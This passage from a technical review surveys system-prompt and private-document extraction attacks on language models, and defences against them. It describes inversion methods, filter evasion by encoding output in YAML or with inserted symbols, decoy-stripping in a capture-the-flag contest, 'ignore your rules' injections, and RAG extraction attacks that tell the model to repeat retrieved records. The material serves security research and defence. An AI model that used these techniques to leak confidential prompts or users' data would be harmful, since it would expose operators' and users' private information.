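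When the inverter made mistakes, it often kept the form of the prompt but changed the facts. In one case, the prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out, and the inverter reconstructed it as a question about whether *The Catcher in the Rye* won a Pulitzer Prize in the year it came out.

Few services return a full list of probabilities, but some let customers raise the score of a chosen word. An adversary can search for the smallest increase that makes that word the model's first choice, which shows how unlikely the word was before. Each query halves the range of possible values, so 16 bits of precision would take 16 queries per word, or 512,000 queries for a vocabulary of 32,000 words. Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return only text and always pick the most likely word.

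### Reading only the text

In 2024, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov showed that the text of a model's answers is often enough to reconstruct a hidden prompt. Their inverter uses 64 answers, while an earlier inverter used one list of probabilities. The new inverter recovered 21% of prompts exactly on Llama 2 Chat, almost as many as the earlier one, and was trained on 30,000 prompts instead of 2.3 million.

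For system prompts, the 64 answers came from four ordinary requests. One asked the assistant for 16 short sentences describing itself, and another for 16 examples of questions it could answer. A filter can't distinguish such requests from a curious customer's. Having the model always pick the most likely word would do little to protect the prompt either, because the variety in the answers comes from the requests rather than from random sampling.

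The results depended heavily on the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained this inverter on system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real applications. On more prompts of the same kind, GPT-4o judged 99% of the reconstructions likely to produce output similar to the original's. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, the figure was 65.5%. The average BLEU score also fell from 37 to 6, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap in short runs of words.

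More answers of the same kind improve the reconstruction only slightly. Increasing the number of answers from 64 to 256 raised the BLEU score of the inverter for user prompts from 56.8 to 57.7.

Ordinary answers also reveal nothing about instructions that the queries never trigger. Zhang and colleagues describe an assistant that acts as a historian until the user types the word "CHANGE", and then as a technology forecaster. Without the keyword, their method would recover only the historian's instructions. Similarly, someone who asked only about cleaning products and never mentioned a school would have trouble finding the exception for chemistry teachers in a safety specification.

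### Stronger methods of 2025 and 2026

Nazir and colleagues reduced the number of probabilities an adversary has to read. A model computes its whole list of probabilities from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so a few thousand of the probabilities determine all the others. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that an adversary needs about 4,600 instead of 100,277. This made it practical to read the probabilities for many tokens of a reply, which helps because some hidden words can be recovered only when the model writes something related. In one example, "fear" in the reply revealed "afraid" in the prompt. A provider can block the attack by no longer letting customers adjust word scores.

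Among methods that read text, Li and Klabjan's *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) needs only five answers and no training. It has a language model propose prompts and improve them step by step. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model to write backwards. They had the target model generate a text starting from each token in its vocabulary, then trained the small model on the reversed texts. After further training on 400 real prompts and their answers, the small model could take a single new answer in reverse and write the prompt, last word first.

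Suhail and colleagues report an exact match of 64.8% on 100 short prompts to Qwen3-0.6B Chat, a very small model, compared with 25.4% for the method of Zhang and colleagues and less than 1% for *Reverse Prompt Engineering*. The 64.8% is probably not the share of prompts recovered whole, and may instead count matching tokens. A perfect copy scores 100 for token overlap, so the average overlap should be at least as high as the share of perfect copies, but the paper reports an average of 63.6. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the reported exact match was 17%.

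Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, trained a small network to convert the target model's answers into that model's internal representation, from which the target model itself writes the prompt. The adversary needs a copy of the model, which is easy to get if its developer has published the weights. Making the output moderately more random hardly affected the attack. At twice the standard setting, exact recovery fell from about 7% to 4.6%, and at more extreme settings the attack became much less successful. Adding noise inside the model protected the prompt better, but even a fairly mild setting reduced the quality of the model's answers by about 8%.

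The exact recovery rates below are all for Llama 2 7B Chat. The two rows for Ye and colleagues come from different test prompts than the other rows.

| Method | What the adversary reads | Hidden text | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Inversion* | Probabilities for one token | Short instructions | 23% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 answers | Short instructions | 21% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for 64 tokens | Short instructions | 51% |
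| Ye and colleagues | One answer | Short instructions | 10% |
| Ye and colleagues | Eight answers | Synthetic system prompts | 0.4% |

System prompts are much harder to reconstruct than short instructions. The inverter of Nazir and colleagues scored 79 BLEU on instructions and 11 on real GPT Store prompts. Ye and colleagues recovered only 2 of 500 system prompts exactly, although GPT-4o judged 94.2% of their reconstructions to be close to the original. A close reconstruction is enough for someone who wants to copy an application, but the similarity judgment is much weaker evidence about a specific secret such as the refund limit, because a judge of overall similarity might overlook a wrong number.

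An inverter fills gaps with whatever was typical in its training data. From answers to general questions, it might correctly infer that the shop's assistant handles repairs, orders and refunds, which a customer could have guessed. But those answers hardly depend on the limit, so no inverter could recover it from them. An adversary who wants the limit has to ask questions whose answers depend on it.

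### The minimum number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin's earlier formula for the minimum number of queries relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links how often a guess is wrong to how much uncertainty remains. With K equally likely secrets, the adversary starts with log₂ K bits of uncertainty. After N answers that leak at most I bits each, at least log₂ K − N × I bits remain.

An adversary whose final guess is wrong with probability at most ε can't have much uncertainty left. Someone who knew the secret could correct the guess by first saying whether it was right, which takes at most one bit. If it was wrong, giving the true value would take at most log₂ K more bits, but this happens only in a fraction ε of cases. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + ε log₂ K, which leads to the formula:

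N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

For Lena's four-digit code and a 10% chance of error, the numerator is about 10.96 bits. The adversary needs at least 220 queries if each answer leaks 0.05 bits, and at least 22 if each leaks 0.5 bits. A six-digit code has a hundred times as many possible values, but at 0.05 bits per answer it raises the minimum only from 220 queries to 339.

A real attack can come close to the minimum number of queries if the model answers well-chosen questions truthfully. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, report recovering an n-bit key from a simulated company assistant with about n yes-or-no questions. The model can also reveal an answer without stating it. In one of their examples, the adversary asks for a joke if the password contains the letter A and a weather report if it doesn't.

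### Secrets with only two possible values

The formula gives no useful minimum for a yes-or-no secret, such as whether Karl belongs to a trade union, because the numerator is negative when K = 2. A sharper form of Fano's inequality gives a minimum of (1 − h(ε)) / I, where h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability ε. For a 1% chance of error, the adversary needs about 0.92 bits of information.

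Kaneko and Baldwin instead give a simpler minimum, log₂(1/ε) / I, for every kind of secret. For a 1% chance of error, the formula requires 6.6 bits, but a yes-or-no fact contains only one. One truthful answer is enough to settle whether Karl is a member, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven answers.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. By Fano's inequality, the answers must leak at least the starting uncertainty minus whatever may remain at the end. The paper argues that at most log₂(1/ε) bits may remain, and wrongly concludes from this that the answers must leak at least that many.

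The simplified formula can also be wrong when answers are unreliable. Suppose a model answers correctly about Karl 60% of the time, with independent errors. Each answer then leaks about 0.029 bits. Under the simplified formula, an adversary needs at least 229 queries for a 1% chance of error, but an adversary who sends 131 and takes the majority answer is wrong only about 1% of the time. The sharper formula gives a minimum of 32, which is consistent with this attack.

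For secrets with many possible values, the simplified formula usually holds but is weak. It gives 67 queries for the alarm code at 0.05 bits and a 10% chance of error, while the full formula gives 220.

### Adding up the leaks

For secrets with many possible values, Kaneko and Baldwin calculate the total leak by multiplying the leak from one answer by the number of answers. If every answer is an independent reading of the same secret, the true total is at most that, because the information in the answers overlaps. A hundred of the unreliable answers about Karl would add up to 2.9 bits, again more than there is to learn. The calculation still gives a valid minimum for the number of answers an adversary needs, since overlap can only raise that number.

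Adaptive attacks cause a more serious problem because Kaneko and Baldwin define I as the most that an answer can reveal to someone who has seen no answers yet, and the same kind of answer can reveal far more later in the attack.

Suppose a system will say only whether Lena's code is in a given set of up to 100 codes. At the start, an answer leaks at most 0.081 bits on average, because it is almost always "no". With that value of I, the formula requires at least 136 queries for a 10% chance of error. But an adversary can always identify the code with at most 106 queries. They split the 10,000 codes into 100 sets of 100, find the right set with at most 99 queries, and then use seven more to repeatedly halve the codes that remain. The formula's figure is too high because it uses the initial leak for every query, while some of the last seven answers leak a full bit each.

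The formula is correct if I is the most any answer can leak at any stage, including to an adversary who has already narrowed the secret down. In this example, that makes I one bit and lowers the minimum from 136 queries to 11. A developer who measures the leak only at the start of an attack could therefore greatly overestimate how many queries an adversary needs to recover the secret.

### What the experiments measured

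Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models at four levels of disclosure: answer text alone, text with token probabilities, text with visible reasoning, and all three together. Attacks took about a thousand queries with text alone, a hundred with probabilities and a few dozen with reasoning. Doubling the measured leak roughly halved the number of queries for adaptive attacks, but this relationship disappeared when requests were only rephrased. Making the models' output less random reduced the leak and slowed attacks.

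These measurements show how much extra output helps an attacker, but not how many bits of a prompt each answer leaks. The researchers measured how much an answer revealed about a success flag, which was "yes" if the recovered text had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.80. A yes-or-no flag holds at most one bit, however long the prompt is. A text can also pass this threshold with the wrong refund limit, as in the bicycle shop example.

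The flag may also explain part of the relationship between leakage and queries. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, its flag is almost always "no" and holds only 0.011 bits, compared with 0.081 bits for an attack that works once in 100 attempts. The better attack needs a tenth as many queries, and its maximum measurable leakage is about seven times as high, regardless of how much the answers reveal about the prompt.

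Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leak with methods that give a lower limit, which they call conservative. For a defender the estimate is optimistic, because an attack could succeed with fewer queries if the true leak is larger. Their system-prompt attacks also started from instructions such as "print the whole system message", so the query counts apply to extraction rather than reconstruction from harmless answers.

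### Harmless answers to a forbidden question

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether harmless answers can be combined to reveal dangerous knowledge that a model learned in training, rather than text in its context. They distinguish an adversary who wants the model to produce a forbidden output from one who wants to infer forbidden information, much like the difference between extraction and reconstruction.

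In one attack, a small language model breaks a forbidden question into harmless ones and sends them to a larger model. It then extracts the useful part of each reply to answer the original question. Someone planning to defraud pensioners, for instance, might ask which scams the police warn about and why victims tend to believe a caller.

The test used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. The same filter checked every message to and from the larger model. Glukhov and colleagues scored each attack by the small model's final confidence in the correct answer and by how much the attack had raised that confidence. They compared their own attack with PAIR, which keeps rewriting a forbidden request until the model complies.

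| Small model and subject | Score, harmless questions | Score, PAIR | Flags per attack, harmless questions | Flags per attack, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

The harmless questions revealed more in every case, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could be due to chance. They also triggered the filter less often. The attacks typically took six exchanges.

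These scores can't predict how fast a hidden prompt would leak. Facts about chemistry are the same everywhere, so an adversary can collect them from several models or from books, while the shop's refund limit is only in the assistant's context. The shop also has the advantage of being able to specify exactly which number is secret, whereas nobody can specify all the facts that might contribute to a weapon.

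The mathematics applies to both kinds of secret. Glukhov and colleagues considered a system that limits the leak from each answer to a fixed amount. They proved that k queries chosen in advance leak at most k times that amount, plus an extra term for connections between the answers. The extra term is necessary because, as in the example of Karl's firm, subtracting one salary total from another can reveal Karl's exact salary even when each total reveals almost nothing about him. The term is zero if the answers have no such connection.

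They also describe enforcing the limit by returning empty replies at random. If an ordinary answer could leak up to 0.5 bits and the limit is 0.05, the system has to withhold nine replies out of ten. To set this rate, an operator has to know the most that any question could reveal to any adversary, which is very hard to calculate for a language model.

Even at the right rate, withholding replies mostly inconveniences honest users. For the alarm code, withholding nine replies out of ten would raise the minimum from 22 queries to 220, which a script could send in a few minutes. A customer of the bicycle shop would have to ask each question ten times, on average, to get a reply.

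## Filters, trained refusal and detection of suspicious queries, 2023 to 2026

Most practical defences try to detect replies or requests that leak confidential context, or change what the model could leak, rather than withhold replies at random.

### Searching the output for matching text

The simplest filter compares each reply with the hidden prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested one that returned an empty reply whenever the output shared five consecutive words with the prompt. It cut extraction to zero on Vicuna 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against their original requests, which asked for a verbatim copy.

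Zhang and colleagues then changed the requests. One version told the model to put a special symbol between words, and another told it to shift every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so that the adversary could undo the change afterwards. The filter still stopped almost everything on Alpaca-7B, a small model that couldn't follow such instructions. On Llama 2 Chat 70B, the adversary recovered between 68% and 80% of prompts, depending on the collection. Most successes came from the symbols, because none of the models in this test could shift letters reliably. They expected that more capable models would offer more ways round a filter.

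A text filter has little to match when a model reveals a secret in pieces. The reply "Staff approval is only needed above 40 euros" shares only two consecutive words with the bicycle shop's prompt, and a "yes" to a refund request shares none.

The filter can also block correct answers. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) applied the five-word rule to prompts containing worked maths problems. Llama 3.1 70B kept 38% of its usual accuracy and the 8B version kept 5%, presumably because correct solutions reused phrases from the worked examples.

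### The 2024 capture-the-flag contest

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results of a contest at SaTML, a machine-learning security conference. The organisers placed a random code of six letters and digits in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. Defenders could combine added instructions, a Python filter and a second language model that edited the output. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted, after checking that the models still worked for unrelated tasks.

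Attackers could first practise without limit on copies that held other codes. In the scored phase, they had ten guesses per defence, and each conversation lowered their score, so a team that needed 21 conversations earned no basic score. Each code had about 57 billion possible values, so blind guessing was useless. Attackers still broke every defence at least once.

All three winning defences put fake codes in the prompt as decoys. Attackers extracted the decoys one by one, telling the model to ignore each, until the real code appeared. Some filters also changed the case of letters. One attacking team had the model repeat a word beginning with each character of the code, three times for a digit, four for a small letter and five for a capital. The filter found no code to remove, but the team could read the code from the words. In a few cases, attackers extracted one character of the code per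 conversation.

Filters sometimes helped the attackers, because a reply containing the real code could look different after filtering from one containing a wrong guess. Some teams used this difference to check guesses without using any of their ten allowed attempts. The auditors' refusals leaked information in the same way.

### A small chance, many times over

Only 4% of the contest's 137,063 conversations produced a code. A low rate like this can sound reassuring, but an adversary needs to succeed only once. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

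1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of an adversary's attempts independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts.

However, the attempts are probably not independent. The 1% may be an average over different targets. If one shop in a hundred has a prompt that leaks at every attempt and the others never leak, an attacker who makes 300 attempts on a randomly chosen shop still has only a 1% chance of success. Similar requests also tend to fail together, and attackers reuse their wording; only 30% of the opening messages in the contest were distinct.

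The contest's results suggest that attempts did not succeed independently of one another. Teams held an average of about 116 conversations with each defence they attacked. If each conversation had an independent 4% chance of revealing the code, at least one of 116 would succeed 99% of the time. Teams obtained the code in only 610 of 1,186 team-defence pairings (51%). Some pairings had few conversations, which explains part of the gap, but successes were also concentrated, averaging about nine in each pairing that had any.

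Dependence between attempts can also help the adversary. A team that had identified the decoys was more likely to succeed next time, and each of 300 failed attempts may have revealed something. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 95%.

### Added instructions and trained ranking

An instruction to keep the prompt secret works only if the model gives it priority over the user's request. Developers therefore train models to put the system prompt first, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no established method could guarantee that a model would always follow its system prompt. Models have improved since. In an October 2026 test by Serpa and colleagues, many of the strongest models never revealed their code.

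Trained refusal still depends on recognising a request for the prompt. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi tested this in April 2026 in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*. They wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive details and kept the 46 that the models protected against direct questions. Then they asked each model to print its instructions in a format such as Morse code or YAML, which is common in configuration files.

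They also had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrite the prompts as explicit lists of rules. The new rules banned partial disclosure and took priority over anything the user asked for, but did not mention any format. The table gives the share of prompts that leaked at least in part:

| Model | Morse code, original prompt | YAML, original prompt | YAML, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7% | 96% | 63% |
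| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 85% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 61% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 89% | 54% |

Sahu and colleagues think the models treated the YAML request as a formatting task. Rewriting the prompts reduced leaks considerably, but GPT-OSS-120B did the rewriting and also judged which replies leaked. The researchers tested the new prompts with the same requests and did not look for others that would defeat the new rules.

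The same limitation applies to a larger drop reported in November 2026. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, added an instruction to GPT-4o's system prompt to ignore all requests for its instructions or configuration. They measured the share of the prompt's key terms, such as its tools and rules, that each attack recovered. The instruction reduced the share recovered by their own attack, the strongest without the instruction, from 49.9% to 14.6%. Zheng and colleagues had called the 18% reduction from their detailed warning a practical upper bound for defences of this kind. The two studies measured different things, but the later result makes that bound hard to defend.

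Li and colleagues point out that none of the attacks they tested was built to get past a defence. Under their rules, an attack also ended and counted as a failure once the service refused a request as a suspected extraction. A real adversary would read the refusal and try something else, perhaps a request for YAML. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found added instructions effective, but only against requests the researchers had written by hand.

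An instruction to ignore requests for the prompt had no obvious effect on two attacks in the November study that never make such requests. Both reconstruct the prompt from ordinary answers, and one is the method of Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov. With the instruction, their scores rose slightly, from 1.1% to 1.8% and from 5.4% to 7.4%, but both recovered little either way, so the rise means nothing in itself.

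Ranking instructions has the same gap. It settles conflicts between the developer's and the user's instructions, but a customer who asks for a 30-euro refund creates none. Following the developer's instructions more reliably can even make reconstruction easier. If the assistant always applies its refund limit correctly, and the limit is a whole number of euros from 1 to 100, a customer can find it with seven requests.

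### Replacing the prompt with numbers

Another group of defences is designed to make the recited text useless if an attacker gets the model to recite its prompt. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early version, and the ProxyPrompt method of Zhuang and colleagues develops the idea further.

A model first converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers. ProxyPrompt discards the words and searches directly for lists that make the model answer about a hundred typical queries as it did with the original prompt. The lists must also make it answer "Stop stealing the prompts!" when someone asks for the prompt. The resulting lists correspond poorly to real words, with a similarity of about 0.11 to the nearest token in the vocabulary, on a scale where a real word scores 1.

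Zhuang and colleagues tested 264 combinations of model and prompt with 193 extraction requests from earlier studies. They counted a prompt as leaked if the adversary's best guess contained the meaning of at least one of the prompt's sentences. By this measure, ProxyPrompt protected 94.7% of the prompts and the five-word filter 42.8%. With ProxyPrompt, the model kept at least 93% of its usual performance in every group of tests. The 14 prompts that leaked under ProxyPrompt revealed only the general task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Zhuang and colleagues report that the method also worked in multi-turn conversations and against adaptive attacks.

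The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a shop that rents a model from a provider can't use it unless the provider offers it. The first condition also limits what the method can hide, because a successful replacement for the bicycle shop's prompt has to approve 40 euros and send 41 to a manager, as the original did. The method can protect the wording of the prompt, but a customer who tries different amounts will find the same limit.

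### Answering without the secret

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) tries to prevent both partial leaks and refusals that reveal information. The system generates a reply with the real prompt and tests whether it leaks. If it does, the system generates another reply from a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions, so the user sees an answer in either case.

PromptKeeper's test averages the log probabilities that the model assigned to a reply's tokens while writing them, given the hidden prompt and the query. A reply that copies the prompt should have a high average, because each word is easy to predict from the prompt. Before the service opens, the operator collects two sets of these averages, one from replies written with the hidden prompt and one from replies to unrelated queries, written without the prompt. For each new reply, PromptKeeper calculates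 how likely the reply's average is in each set and takes the ratio.

The operator chooses how strict the cut-off is. At the standard setting, the test is meant to pass at most 5% of leaking replies, so an adversary who provokes 100 leaking replies might see about five. With a looser setting, replies follow the real prompt more closely but leak more.

Jiang and colleagues use the example of an assistant that drafts emails of at most 100 words to show why the second reply matters. The adversary tells it to say "I draft at most 20 words", then tries other numbers up to 200. A version of the system that only blocks leaking replies gives no reply when the number is close to 100, which confirms the limit. The full version repeats the sentence every time, because a model with a dummy prompt will repeat it too.

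They measured how similar an adversary's reconstruction was to the real prompt, using embeddings scaled to 100. The "no prompt" column shows what an adversary would score if the model had never received the prompt:

| Model and attack | No defence | PromptKeeper | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, requests for the prompt | 91.0 | 73.1 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary questions | 90.9 | 85.0 | 83.0 |
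| Mistral 7B, ordinary questions | 91.5 | 86.8 | 83.5 |

PromptKeeper was as effective against direct requests as removing the prompt. It removed about three quarters of the measurable leak through ordinary questions on Llama and about 60% on Mistral. An added instruction not to disclose the prompt worked in 18% of cases against direct requests and in none against ordinary questions.

PromptKeeper and simulatable auditing both try to stop the act of blocking a reply from revealing anything. A simulatable auditor does this by deciding whether to block without using the secret. PromptKeeper uses the secret to decide, which lets it pass harmless replies that a simulatable auditor would have to block. However, it lacks the auditor's guarantee, because it is safe only if the adversary doesn't notice that a blocked reply has been replaced, so the replacement has to look natural for every query.

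Replacing the real prompt with a dummy unnoticed is easy when an adversary asks for a sentence to be repeated, but much harder when a customer asks for a refund. The dummy prompt contains nothing about the shop's refunds, so the assistant might suddenly reply that it can't handle payments. If it did this only for certain amounts, an adversary could learn as much from the change as from a refusal.

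PromptKeeper also checks each reply separately. If it lets the shop's refund decisions through, a customer can still combine them to work out the refund limit. If it replaces them all, the assistant can no longer use the limit.

The method also requires the operator to have the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full, and to repeat the preparation for each new prompt. That adds a lot of work for assistants that place different documents in the context for every query. Jiang and colleagues tested the method only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

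### Detecting an attack from the queries

Detectors check the messages a user sends. *Proxy Barrier* (2025) passes each message to a second model that is told only to repeat it. If the message contains an instruction such as "ignore your rules", the second model may follow it instead of repeating it, and the system then blocks the message. The paper reports up to 98.8% effectiveness. But the system checks each message alone, and the second model would repeat an ordinary question such as "Can I have 30 euros back for a scratched frame?", so the question would pass even if it were one of many used to reconstruct the confidential context.

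*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) presents AdvGuard, which examines a user's whole session. A classifier first scores each query and blocks obvious requests for the system prompt. AdvGuard then links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. An adversary who keeps rewording a request produces a large, tightly linked cluster. A statistical test picks out unusually large clusters, and a small neural network uses the pattern of links to classify each one as an attack or not.

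Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on a mix of one attack query to every nine ordinary ones, with the attack queries drawn from four methods. AdvGuard caught between 91.14% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. In longer conversations, the classifier for single queries caught 69% of attacks, while the complete system caught all of them.

They also let two automated attacks react to the defended model's replies. LeakAgent, which trains an attacking model by trial and error, was the more successful. The table gives its results on Qwen 2.5, where it did best against every defence:

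| Defence | Whole prompt appeared in the guess | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.94 |
| Protective instructions around the user's message | 95% | 0.91 |
| Output filter | 33% | 0.66 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 14% | 0.61 |
| AdvGuard | 9% | 0.52 |
| PromptKeeper | 3% | 0.34 |

AdvGuard performed almost as well as PromptKeeper without seeing the secret prompt, the replies or the model's probabilities. Like a simulatable auditor, it decides whether to refuse without using the secret, so its refusals don't give the secret away. But it checks only whether the queries look like an attack and doesn't calculate what the answers reveal.

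False alarms would matter more in real use than in the test. If one query in a thousand came from an adversary, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would produce about 34 false alarms for every correct one. But the rate varied with the kind of ordinary query, and in half of the 20 tests it was below 0.1%, which would mean less than one false alarm per attack query. AdvGuard also blocks the rest of a session once it has classified a cluster as an attack, so an honest customer flagged by mistake loses more than one reply.

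Nayan and colleagues exclude adversaries who spread their queries over several accounts. They argue that spreading or rewording queries makes an attack less efficient, which is true of attacks that need hundreds of attempts. But AdvGuard examines a cluster only once it contains 30 queries. A customer needs about seven refund requests to find the shop's limit, and fourteen yes-or-no questions are enough to find Lena's alarm code. Unless the first classifier flags one of these queries, the adversary will have finished before AdvGuard compares them.

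## Extracting private documents through many questions, 2024 to 2026

Finding the bicycle shop's refund limit takes about seven queries, but copying a company's files takes hundreds because the assistant has only a few files in its context at a time.

Assistants that answer questions about files mostly use retrieval-augmented generation, which places relevant documents in the model's context before it answers. The system computes an embedding for every document in advance. When a question arrives, the system computes the question's embedding and adds the k documents with the closest embeddings to the context. The user sees the answer but usually not the documents.

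An adversary has to get the search to fetch documents they haven't seen yet, and then get the model to disclose them. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) divides each attack query into one part for each task, and a query yields nothing new unless both parts succeed.

### How coverage grows

Suppose the assistant that reads Lena's mail can search 1,000 emails and fetches ten per question. A stranger asks when the office accepts deliveries and adds an instruction to repeat all the emails in the context word for word. If the model obeys, the stranger gets ten emails about deliveries, one of which mentions a visit from a locksmith. The stranger then asks about the locksmith, and the next ten emails may include the one with the alarm code. The stranger can use each new email to find more subjects to ask about.

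Copying the whole mailbox this way takes at least 100 queries, and only if no email comes up twice. If each query instead fetched ten emails at random, the expected share of N emails seen after Q queries would be about

1 − e^(−kQ/N)

For Lena's mailbox, that is 63% after 100 queries and 95% after 300. The later queries mostly bring back emails the stranger already has.

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to model an adversary who sends random passages of text. The paper's experiment shows that the formula overestimates how much the adversary recovers. When each query retrieved ten records from a collection of 1,000, random passages recovered 21% of the collection after 100 queries and 32.5% after 300. The model refused 7% of these queries, which explains only a little of the gap. Most of it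 probably arises because some records resemble many passages, while others resemble almost none.

### The attacks of 2024

The first attacks on these systems used fixed lists of queries. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes one that took random text from web pages and another that took questions from a public data set. Both added a command to repeat the retrieved documents. Even these simple attacks worked on many public assistants. Zhenting Qi's team got 25 customised versions of ChatGPT to leak stored text with at most two queries each, according to He and colleagues, who also cite a study that found leaked files in 618 of 1,331 such assistants, including a bank's internal audit records.

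Later that year, attacks began to use the text they had already recovered to write new queries. RAG-Thief has a language model continue a leaked passage and sends the continuation as the next query. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automates the whole process with a freely available model to extract as much of the collection as possible.

### SECRET

He and colleagues compared four of the 2024 attacks with their new attack, SECRET. They built one collection from 1,000 patients' exchanges with doctors and another from 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They tested each collection with four models, which received ten records per query. A record counted as recovered only if the copy differed in at most about a tenth of its characters. Without the collections, the same attack recovered nothing, so the models weren't reciting the records from their training data.

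SECRET first searches for an instruction that the target model will follow. One language model proposes wordings, and another scores the target's replies by how closely they follow the instruction to repeat everything. The search sent Gemini 2.0 Flash fewer than 16 queries on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused every early wording, which left the search with nothing to improve on, so the researchers started from a wording that had worked on Gemini.

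The attack keeps that instruction and varies the text that steers the search. It sends random passages until one brings up a new record. It then blends that record with details from unrelated text, which tends to fetch similar records it hasn't seen. When a subject stops yielding anything new, the attack goes back to random passages.

The table shows how much of the medical collection the attacks recovered in 300 queries. The defensive instruction prohibited the model from directly disclosing retrieved information and required it to reject any request to repeat its input.

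| Model | Best 2024 attack, no instruction | Best 2024 attack, with instruction | SECRET, no instruction | SECRET, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.1% | 0% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% | 16.4% | 49.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.2% | 0% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 17.8% | 48.7% | 49.4% |

After 100 queries, SECRET had already recovered between 19% and 30% of the medical records. It recovered 32% to 37% of the emails in 300 queries, again with hardly any difference between models with and without the instruction.

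With the instruction in place, GPT-4o mini refused at least 99.7% of the queries in each of the 2024 attacks but only 5.7% of SECRET's. The instruction therefore worked well against attacks its author could have foreseen but barely worked against one that adapted to it. Three other defensive instructions made no real difference either.

Refusal rates alone can mislead. Without the instruction, Claude refused none of RAG-Thief's queries, yet the attack recovered no medical records. Claude presumably summarised the records or answered in some other way. The test counts this as complete protection, although a summary of Lena's email could still contain the alarm code.

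The same problem affects one defence that He and colleagues tried, in which a second model summarises the retrieved records before the main model sees them. Summarising cut the share of nearly exact copies on GPT-4o mini from 45.5% to zero. The recovered text still had an average embedding similarity of 0.91 to the originals, which He and colleagues take as a sign that much private information remained. Such scores cluster near the maximum, so they can't be used to work out how many names or diagnoses survived. The loss in answer quality is clearer, as a judging model preferred the answers based on summaries in only about 20% of comparisons with normal answers.

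Other defences left more of the collection exposed. Mixing in an equal number of public documents reduced the share recovered in 300 queries to 33.5%. Fetching fewer records per query slows the attack proportionally but also gives honest users worse answers. A filter that compared each reply with the retrieved records caught nothing once the attacker told the model to put spaces between letters. A detector for malicious instructions caught the versions of the attack written for two of the models but missed those written for the other two. It also flagged 96% of a set of complex but harmless prompts.

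By late 2026, attackers no longer needed a language model to write their queries. SNAPRAG (Coşğun and colleagues) changes fragments of a leaked passage until the passage's embedding is far enough from everything already recovered. It extracted up to 96.9% of a collection within a fixed number of queries, and between 50.7% and 96.3% from systems that screened both queries and replies. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates which topics a collection covers to choose the next query.

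### Ordinary questions

All of these attacks instruct the model to copy its documents, and a filter or a well-trained model can recognise that instruction. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents IKEA, an attack that doesn't need one. It uses natural questions about keywords from earlier answers and collects the facts in the assistant's replies.

Following keywords tends to lead back to the same few subjects. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces RAGCrawler, which records every person, thing and relationship mentioned so far and looks for gaps. If a software company's support assistant has described three faults but explained how to repair only two, RAGCrawler's next question would be how to repair the third.

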